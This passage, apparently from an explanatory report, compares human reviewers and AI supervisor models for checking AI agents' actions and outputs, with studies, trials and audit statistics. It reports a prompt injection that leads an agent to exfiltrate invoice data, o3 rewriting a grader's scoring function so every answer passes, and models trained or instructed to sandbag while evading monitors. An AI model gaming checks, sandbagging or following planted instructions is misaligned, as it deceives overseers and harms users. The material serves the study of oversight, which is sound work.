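Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from a reversible change in the user's own workspace to irreversible damage across a company. A score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

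Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures come from real work rather than planted commands, but they don't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. The engineer at Gusto, for example, checks every command on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people were the better reviewers.

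Counting only flagged sessions could also make auto mode look safer than manual mode when the two are equally safe. Suppose Anthropic had 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious unintended harm. If its safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, which is the published gap. Auto-mode sessions could be flagged more often if, for example, an action that auto mode had already blocked was enough to get a session flagged.

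The model that graded the sessions could have made the same mistakes as the classifier. If both misread vague requests as permission, the grader would undercount unintended harm in auto mode. A better test would randomly assign similar sessions to the two modes and have people grade a sample without knowing each session's mode.

### What independent experiments found

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, including emails, a trip to the airport and some purchases. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven went beyond them, and included reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

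The 34 people who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the same 18 actions and either allowed each one or escalated it to a person. It escalated all seven unrequested actions and three of the eleven necessary ones. If escalating had meant blocking, the model would have blocked every unrequested action, but also 27% of the necessary ones, compared with about 6% for people. Which is better depends on how harmful it is to allow an unrequested action compared with blocking a necessary one. In the study, however, people made the final decision on the escalated actions, and they approved 46% of the unrequested ones.

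Yan counted an action as overreach if the task hadn't called for it, whether or not the person liked the idea, so not all of those approvals were mistakes. One of the unrequested actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who reviewed everything allowed it. They may have been glad of the help. Excluding that action lowers their approval rate for unrequested actions from 40% to 32%.

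People also do better with better evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless you know what the agent did earlier. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an external auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An instruction planted in a document then leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called "report.csv". When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

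They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
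| The same information, organised around what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information: the exact details of the action, the user's instructions and the log. Organising that information around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen the difference could be chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. In the hardest cases, the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people still approved 7 of 30 such cases with each of the two fullest screens.

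Compared with the short description, the better evidence on the last screen doubled the time per decision and raised the share of unsafe requests that people caught from 45% to about 76%. The extra time is worthwhile when there are few requests and each one matters. A team that can't keep up with its queue might catch more unsafe requests overall by reading twice as many short descriptions.

Reviewers may also believe an organised summary when it is wrong. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Hossain and colleagues link each statement to the recorded events behind it so that people can check it. They didn't test whether people notice a false summary, and they say this needs to be studied next.

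People did far better in both experiments than in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that bad requests were much more common. Half the requests were unsafe in the study by Hossain and colleagues, and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a whole session. The studies also differ in their tasks and in the people they recruited, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from rarity. Hossain and colleagues warn that professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently from their volunteers. Bad requests are usually rare in real work, so experiments in which they are common probably overstate how many of them people would catch.

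### When people disagree about the answer

Permission decisions often have a right answer, but the quality of an essay or a conversation is harder to settle, and people judge it less consistently than one might expect. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often one human rater gave the same score as the rounded average of the others, and how often AI judges matched the rounded average of all the raters. The table shows the best of seven AI judge versions for each set of ratings.

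| Material | One human rater | Best AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies from PersonaChat | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| Learners' essays | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Single turns in chatbot conversations | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| Chatbot replies from Topical-Chat | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 55.4% | 71.7% |

A person did clearly better than every AI judge on two of the six sets. On the essays, a single rater and the best AI judge did about equally well, but four of the other six judges matched the human score only 13% to 15% of the time. The table makes AI judges look better than they would be in practice, because it uses the best judge for each set, while a company would have to choose one in advance. The two columns also use slightly different averages, so small gaps between them mean little.

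On the long answers, the AI judges did much better than a single rater, but none did significantly better than a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer. That rule matched the human scores 68.1% of the time.

The customer-reply company would face this kind of disagreement if it asked reviewers to score the tone of a reply. Two staff members might often give different scores, and replacing one with a model could make the scores more consistent without making them more correct. But the staff can settle whether a refund is $84.60 by checking the order.

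Models seem to do better than people on some tasks even when attention isn't the problem. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) reports that models were better at recognising fraud and at resisting pressure from motivated investors. In that study, GPT-4o graded the models' responses. When Claude regraded 250 of them, it scored some measures differently but ranked the seven models in the same order on high-risk cases.

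Experts with enough time can still do better than models at long investigations, as METR's experience with its AI analysts suggests. But this only helps on the cases the experts have time to read.

### What a person adds besides accuracy

A company may want a person involved even if a model makes fewer mistakes. An employee can know things that aren't in any record, such as what a manager promised a customer on the phone. The company could give some of that information to the model, but someone first has to notice that it matters.

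A person can also have the authority to change a rule. If the refund policy treats customers badly after a delivery strike, a supervisor model that applies it correctly will keep approving bad outcomes, but a manager can suspend the policy. Replacing a junior reviewer with a model loses less, because a reviewer who can only approve or reject outputs can't suspend the policy either.

People who can set rules for an AI assistant may not use that power well. In Yan's experiment, a third group of 35 people each set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision. When the assistant then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67% of them. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for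 the people who had set no rules and reviewed everything.

A person can also take responsibility for a decision, which a model can't. Someone has to explain to the customer why the company refused a refund, and put it right if the refusal was wrong. Adding a human reviewer doesn't settle who that is. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that many call for human oversight without saying who should review, what evidence they should have or whether they can overrule the system. If a company gives its staff 20 seconds per reply and no power to change the outcome, nobody has really taken responsibility for the decisions, even though the company can say that a person approved every reply.

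### What EU law requires

For some decisions, EU law requires human involvement however accurate the model is. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

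Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires "natural persons" to oversee high-risk AI systems, so a supervisor model could help them but couldn't replace them. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement and border authorities are sometimes exempt from this requirement.

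These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. One reason was that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. A system already on the market before its start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

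Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies can make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. EU governments want to amend the GDPR, but White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that they had only agreed on their negotiating position.

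A mistake over a small refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but an automated refusal of a loan could be. Article 22 could still apply if a second model checked the refusal, because the decision would still be solely automated. It might also apply if a person approved whatever the models decided, since that person would have no real influence on the outcome.

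## Do people and supervisor models do better together than either alone?

People and supervisor models make different mistakes, so combining their verdicts could give better results than relying on either. Researchers call it complementarity when the combination outperforms both the people alone and the model alone. If it outperforms only the people, the supervisor model would do at least as well by itself.

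Suppose the customer-reply company's staff and supervisor judge the same 1,000 difficult replies without seeing each other's verdicts.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 740 | 110 |
| Supervisor wrong | 60 | 90 |

The supervisor is right on 850 replies and the staff on 800. If the company always knew whom to believe, it would get 910 right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) call the share of cases where only the person is right the "opportunity" (6% here) and the share where only the model is right the "risk" (11%). Always choosing correctly between the two would beat the better one by the smaller of these shares, which here is 6 percentage points.

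In practice, a company needs a router, a rule that decides whose verdict counts on each case. If the router sends the staff 100 of these replies at random, they will correct about 6 of the supervisor's mistakes and add about 11 of their own. If it instead sends them 100 replies on which they correct 30 mistakes and add 10, the number of correct verdicts rises from 850 to 870. The combination beats the supervisor alone only if the staff are more accurate than the supervisor on the cases they receive. Learning-to-defer methods are designed to make this comparison.

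### Combining verdicts by confidence

Google DeepMind researchers successfully combined human and AI raters for fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the most common one. The researchers also recruited 475 people online to rate the sentences.

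The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people, instead of the AI, decided the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

The improvement amounts to about 30 more sentences judged correctly. With an average of 5.5 human ratings per sentence, this took roughly 1,500 ratings, or 50 for each extra correct verdict. At the customer-reply company's $2 a review, each would cost $100, which is still worth paying if an error costs $200. But Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain would probably be smaller on new sentences.

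The AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. No person decided the ratings for those sentences, so even perfect human raters could only have raised the combined accuracy to 93.5%.

### Why the gain often disappears

Later studies on a wider range of tasks found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the 952 test questions and people on 49.9%. The best combination of the two was right on 69.3%, about four more questions than the model alone, which could easily be chance.

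People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the router couldn't identify those questions. On the deception questions, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. These questions were also among the most promising for combining people and the model, because people noticed manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at spotting technical threats.

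People in that study were far less accurate than the model, so they had little room to help. Shi and colleagues found the same problem when the two were almost equally accurate. They collected 3,957 items related to AI safety, such as judging whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The people were right and Claude wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to 78%.

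The researchers tested routing rules on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever did better alone, the person or the model.

DeepMind's AI rater probably did better because it performed a single kind of task and its confidence predicted its accuracy well. As its confidence fell, its accuracy fell faster than people's did. Before building a router, a company can check for this pattern by having staff judge some cases where the supervisor is confident and some where it is unsure.

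People's errors overlap less with a model's errors than a second model's do. Shi and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the two are wrong on exactly the same items. The score was 0.41 for people and a model, and 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Always picking the right answer when either people or a model had it would have given 78% to 79% accuracy on the test items, compared with 75% when picking between the two models. For a company worried about shared errors, people are therefore a better second opinion than another supervisor model, if the company can work out when to ask them.

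### Finding confident mistakes

A router that uses only the supervisor's confidence will miss the supervisor's confident mistakes. Researchers studying preference labels, the records of which of two answers a person prefers, have found other ways to look for these mistakes. Developers use these labels to train language models, and an AI annotator can produce most of them cheaply. Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*, first released in 2024, is a starting point for learning which comparisons to send to people and which to leave to the AI.

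In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) look for labels that don't fit the rest. GPT-4o first labels every comparison, and the researchers use those labels to train a reward model that scores each answer. If the reward model scores the answer GPT-4o rejected higher than the one it preferred, the label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels and is probably wrong. People relabel a batch of these suspicious comparisons, the researchers retrain the reward model, and the process repeats.

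Using human labels for a selected 6% of the comparisons raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on one dataset. On another, using them for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Human labels for the same number of randomly chosen comparisons helped far less. These results may not carry over to a newer annotator or a live review team, because the AI annotator, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and the "human" labels came from existing datasets.

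The corrections also needed extra weight. The full method counted each human label four times and left out many doubtful AI labels. After five rounds, accuracy on the first dataset was 87.7% with those two steps and 75.8% without them. If the customer-reply company retrains its supervisor on a few hundred staff corrections mixed with many thousands of AI labels, the corrections may have almost no effect.

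*RLTHF* would probably miss a mistake that the annotator makes consistently, because the reward model would learn the mistake as part of the pattern. Comparing the annotator with other models can help with this. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, used a small model to predict which of two answers a particular person would prefer. They then estimated how wrong each prediction was likely to be with

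*s* = *μ*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *μ*)*p*²,

where *p* is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and *μ* is the average probability from three other models.

If the small model is completely unsure (*p* = 0.5), the score is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. If it gives a probability of 0.9 and the others also average 0.9, the score is 0.09. But if it gives 0.9 and the others average 0.3, the score is 0.57. A confident prediction that is far from the other models' average therefore goes to a person before an uncertain one.

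With human labels for 20% of the comparisons, this method closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on the small model's labels and training only on correct ones. Choosing the comparisons the small model was least sure about closed 40% to 49% of the gap. The preferences were synthetic, so the test doesn't include the inconsistency of real people.

The customer-reply company could do the same by sending staff the replies that its supervisor model confidently accepts but another model rejects. This won't catch errors that both models miss, so it should work best when the supervisor is a small, cheap model whose mistakes a stronger model can detect.

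Ding and colleagues also let the developer decide whose preferences matter most. In one setting, doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the people gave that group more than a third of the human labels. The company would face a similar choice if its supervisor judged replies to some customers less accurately than replies to others, because a router that maximises average accuracy could leave more errors in the replies to those customers.

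Studies of routing can't show that people and models do better together than either alone if they count every human verdict as correct. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), for example, sorts product-labelling work into cases to automate, cases to give more AI reasoning and cases for people to label. It treats human review as the truth, as the business does. Sending more cases to people therefore can't lower the measured accuracy, even if people get many of those cases wrong.

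### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best evidence on using an AI score to decide how much human attention a case gets comes from a medical trial in which AI sorts X-ray images. The trial divides work between AI and people in a similar way to a system with a supervisor model, but the AI's error rates don't apply to supervisor models because it doesn't supervise another model.

Breast-screening programmes in Sweden normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see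 the AI's risk information and its marks on suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening detected a larger share of the cancers in the AI-supported group, with no increase in false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

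Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them, were 12% less common in the AI group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers did show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse on this measure, as they had set out to do.

The trial shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists alone. It doesn't show whether they also do better than AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by AI. It also can't separate the effect of the triage rule from the effect of showing radiologists the scores and marks.

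The one radiologist who reads the lower-risk examinations still matters. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the trial's version of the software, run on past examinations from Norway, gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found but only 45% of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, a single radiologist would have read the other examinations, and without that reader nobody would have had a chance to notice the cancers in them.

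Another trial did remove that reader. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI labelled 19,917 of about 31,300 examinations as normal without human review, which cut the reading workload by 63.6%. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, who ran the trial, couldn't show that this strategy was at least as good as double reading overall. With digital mammography, it found more cancers but called back more women for further tests, so the overall result isn't evidence that skipping the human reading caused missed cancers.

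### How routing changes the reviewer's job

Once a supervisor model settles the easy cases, people receive only the hard ones, and their accuracy falls. DeepMind's human raters were right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of those where the AI's confidence was low. In the study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, people's accuracy fell from 49.9% on all test questions to 28.4% on those where the model's confidence was lowest. If the customer-reply company measures its staff on a random sample of replies, it will overestimate how many errors they will catch in the queue.

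Errors are also more common in the review queue. DeepMind's AI rater was wrong on 40% of the sentences sent to people, compared with 12% of all sentences, so reviewers approving outputs out of habit should be less of a problem there.

Reviewers can also learn from the flag itself. The Swedish researchers showed radiologists the AI's information "to introduce a beneficial bias", according to Applied Radiology's *MASAI Trial Demonstrates AI-Assisted Mammography Screening Increases Cancer Detection, Decreases Radiologist Workload*. Radiologists may miss fewer cancers when they know an examination is high-risk, and raise fewer false alarms when they know it is low-risk. The customer-reply company's staff would also have good reason to read flagged replies more suspiciously. But the same bias can lead a reviewer to repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

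### Showing the verdict, the evidence or nothing

Jain and colleagues tested how much of an AI rater's output human raters should see. They divided the human raters into ten groups, showed nine groups different parts of the output, and had the tenth work unaided. The table shows how often individual human raters were right on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
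|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than unaided |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong, so it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because raters ignored the large amount of text.

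In a further round, raters who had the evidence took over the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

The harm from showing an AI's answers can be hard to see in the average. Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. Compared with unaided panels, the panels with this help were right 7.3 points more often when Sonnet was right. When Sonnet was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a drop of 16.1 points. Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so the overall change was

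0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points.

That looks nearly harmless. But a company that already has the supervisor's verdicts gains little when people agree with the correct ones, and it loses the corrections it was paying them to make. The share of questions on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. (The researchers did not treat this as a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the fall.)

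Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence in each. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on a set of personal conversations. Sonnet may have written a more convincing explanation for its top answer than for the others.

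Giving raters AI help can also skew the router's choices. In another test, Gemini broke each question into parts and filled in most of the answers for people to check. Raters with this help reported more confidence, so a router that compared confidence chose their verdicts more often, but the combination was no more accurate than one with unaided raters.

Showing people evidence is safer than showing them a verdict, but someone still has to choose the evidence. When Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to divide deception questions into smaller ones, the smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. People's accuracy on the deception questions didn't improve. The customer-reply company could avoid this problem by always showing staff the order record and the refund policy, regardless of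 what the supervisor selects.

A third option is to have reviewers decide before they see any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, but neither they nor Shi and colleagues tested it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another breast-screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. Examinations with high AI scores went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them.

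*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in this trial, one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. This tests complementarity more directly than the Swedish triage result does, because it includes the AI alone. But the differences are small enough to be chance, and finding more cancers is only an improvement if false alarms don't rise too much.

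Agreement between a staff member and the supervisor model is stronger evidence when they judge separately. If both independently calculate a refund of $84.60, the company has two reasons to believe the figure, but it may have only one if the staff member saw the model's answer first. Independent review takes longer, so the company could reserve it for large refunds and show staff the evidence for the rest.

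The best choice of what to show reviewers can change as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with more practised raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. A company that tests its review screen only on new staff could therefore choose one that makes experienced reviewers less accurate.

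## How can the supervisor itself be checked?

A company that reviews only flagged outputs doesn't see the errors its supervisor misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 replies, the supervisor flags 5,850, including 900 bad ones, and accepts 94,150, including 100 bad ones. If the accepted replies included 1,000 bad ones instead, the supervisor would be missing more than half of all errors, but the staff's records would look the same.

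Researchers call this the selective labels problem because an earlier decision determines which cases are ever labeled with the correct answer. It also skews later training, so Pinterest mixes in random items when it retrains PinSieve. If the old supervisor accepted every wrong answer about late deliveries, for example, training data drawn only from flagged replies would contain no examples of that mistake.

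### Auditing what the supervisor accepted

The remedy is for people to read a random sample of the accepted replies. The sample has to be large, because only about one accepted reply in 940 is bad. The chance that an audit of 1,000 finds no bad replies at all is

(1 − 100/94,150)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If an audit finds no bad replies, that result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 280 bad replies among those accepted, a miss rate of 24%. If it finds one, the company would estimate 94 bad replies and a miss rate of 9.5%, which is about right. If it finds two, which happens in roughly one audit in five, the estimated miss rate is 17%.

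At $2 a review, the audit costs $2,000 and catches about one $200 error, so it is worth doing only for the information. If the company spread the work out by having staff read 200 accepted replies a day for 20 days, the chance of finding no bad ones would fall to 1.4%, but the result would be an average over a month in which the supervisor's performance may have changed.

Sampling more heavily near the threshold also helps. Suppose 80 of the 100 bad replies are among the 10,000 accepted replies with the lowest confidence, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 84,150. The table shows three ways to choose 1,000 replies. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of bad replies.

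| Replies audited | Bad replies found, on average | Chance of finding none | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1.1 | 35% | 97 |
| 400 near the threshold, 600 from the rest | 3.3 | 3% | 69 |
| 800 near the threshold, 200 from the rest | 6.4 | 0.2% | 97 |

Drawing 80% of the audit sample from replies near the threshold finds six times as many bad replies as random sampling, but it doesn't estimate their total number any better. Each audited reply has to be weighted by the number of replies it represents, as in Pinterest's audits. Only 200 of the audited replies come from the high-confidence group, so a single bad one would add 421 to the estimate. The best split therefore depends on whether the company wants examples to learn from or an accurate miss rate. In either case, it should keep sampling high-confidence replies to catch mistakes the supervisor makes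 with high confidence.

The auditors' mistakes matter too. If they wrongly fail 1% of good replies, an audit of 1,000 replies produces about ten false findings and one real one. The company would then conclude that it had accepted more than 1,000 bad replies that day, when the true number was 100. A second person should therefore check every reply that the first auditor fails, which adds little work because there are only about eleven.

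### Planting known errors

The company can measure the supervisor's miss rate directly by giving it replies already known to be bad. If the supervisor flags 180 of 200, its estimated miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. Finding 200 bad replies in ordinary traffic would mean reading about 20,000 replies.

Jarmak gives an example of 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions has only two defects, so missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a test set with 40 outputs of each type, missing one defect changes it by 2.5 points. The proportions in that set differ from those in the actual traffic, so the company has to reweight the results before calculating an overall error rate.

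How often a supervisor agrees with people is a poor substitute for its miss rate, the share of bad items it fails to catch. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90% of items, but would agree on 82% by chance. If one grader is a person whose verdicts are correct, the other caught only five of the ten bad items.

Planted errors are especially useful when a company wants to reduce false alarms without missing the most serious failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, did this with 21 LLM judges that monitor its products. Only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct, so analysts spent nearly all their time on false alarms. The company softened the judges' criteria, chose a model for each judge separately and ran each judge several times, flagging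 an output only if it failed every run. After these changes, 49% of flags were correct. To check that the judges hadn't become too lax, the team tested them on a synthetic set of egregious failures, and all 21 judges caught every one.

That result is little evidence about milder failures, which softer criteria and a unanimous vote are more likely to let through. Planted errors may also not reveal the mistakes that the supervisor shares with the deployed model, so the best test items are real errors found through audits and complaints.

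A test can also become too easy. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced a benchmark of known errors to measure how well AI models check policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six, and in July one model reached 99% on test cases with a single error. Once several supervisors score that well, the company needs harder items to tell which is better.

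Human auditors need planted errors as well, because people overlook things they rarely see. The blogger Voss describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, published in *Nature* in 2005, in which trained observers searched the same images for common or rare targets. They missed about 7% of the common targets and at least 30% of the rare ones, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect. If the company's auditors miss 30% of bad replies, the chance that they find none in an audit of 1,000 replies rises from 35% to 48%. The company could measure how many errors its auditors miss by mixing known ones into their queue, which might also make the auditors more alert because errors would be less rare.

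### Testing supervisors on labelled transcripts

A company can also test a supervisor on cases that outsiders have labelled. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection for testing AI monitors that contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, of which 1,014 were harmless and 1,676 showed behaviour that could distort a test of the agent, such as reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored) or sandbagging (hiding an ability).

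Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests in October 2026 with newer models as auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every auditor caught the reward hacking in one transcript, where OpenAI's o3 had to write a system to solve a programming problem. o3 found that it shared some code with the grader, and rewrote the scoring function so that every answer would pass.

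Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors can be extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but don't yet seem feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts involve sandbagging. An auditor that detects 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts would catch 800, miss 200 and flag 4,950 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 200, but would also flag more of the 99,000 harmless transcripts. To estimate the total, the company needs to know only how often the auditor makes each kind of mistake, not which transcripts it got wrong.

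The sandbagging figure is probably optimistic. METR found no natural examples in its existing runs, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the reasoning. The reasoning often still revealed the plan to underperform, and METR found that monitors needed access to the reasoning to detect sandbagging well. They could detect reward hacking about equally well without it, because the cheating appears in the agent's code.

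Models trained to hide what they can do are much harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team fine-tune five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose researchers led the exercise, reports that neither automated tools nor people reading random transcripts could pick out the sandbagging models.

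### How common is the problem?

A supervisor's flag rate is not the share of outputs that are bad. It includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

flag rate = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate.

Prevalence here is the base rate. Rearranging gives

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

The customer-reply company's supervisor flags 5.85% of replies, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%. The formula gives 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%, which matches the true share of faulty replies.

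But the company has to estimate both error rates, and when bad outputs are rare, a small mistake in the false-alarm rate can ruin the answer. With a flag rate of 5.85%:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed miss rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 4.5% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 5.5% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 6% | 10% | Below zero |
| 5% | 20% | 1.1% |

Doubling the miss rate barely changes the estimate, but changing the false-alarm rate by half a percentage point changes it by more than half. Most flags are false alarms, so the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the supervisor flagged 30% of outputs, the same half-point change would move the estimate only from 29.4% to 29.0%.

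Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many labels. With 1,000 known-good replies, a false-alarm rate estimated at 5% has a margin of error of about 1.35 points, so the true prevalence could be between zero and about 2.5%. METR's 1,014 reviewed harmless runs leave about the same uncertainty. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore applies best to behaviour that is fairly common compared with the false-alarm rate.

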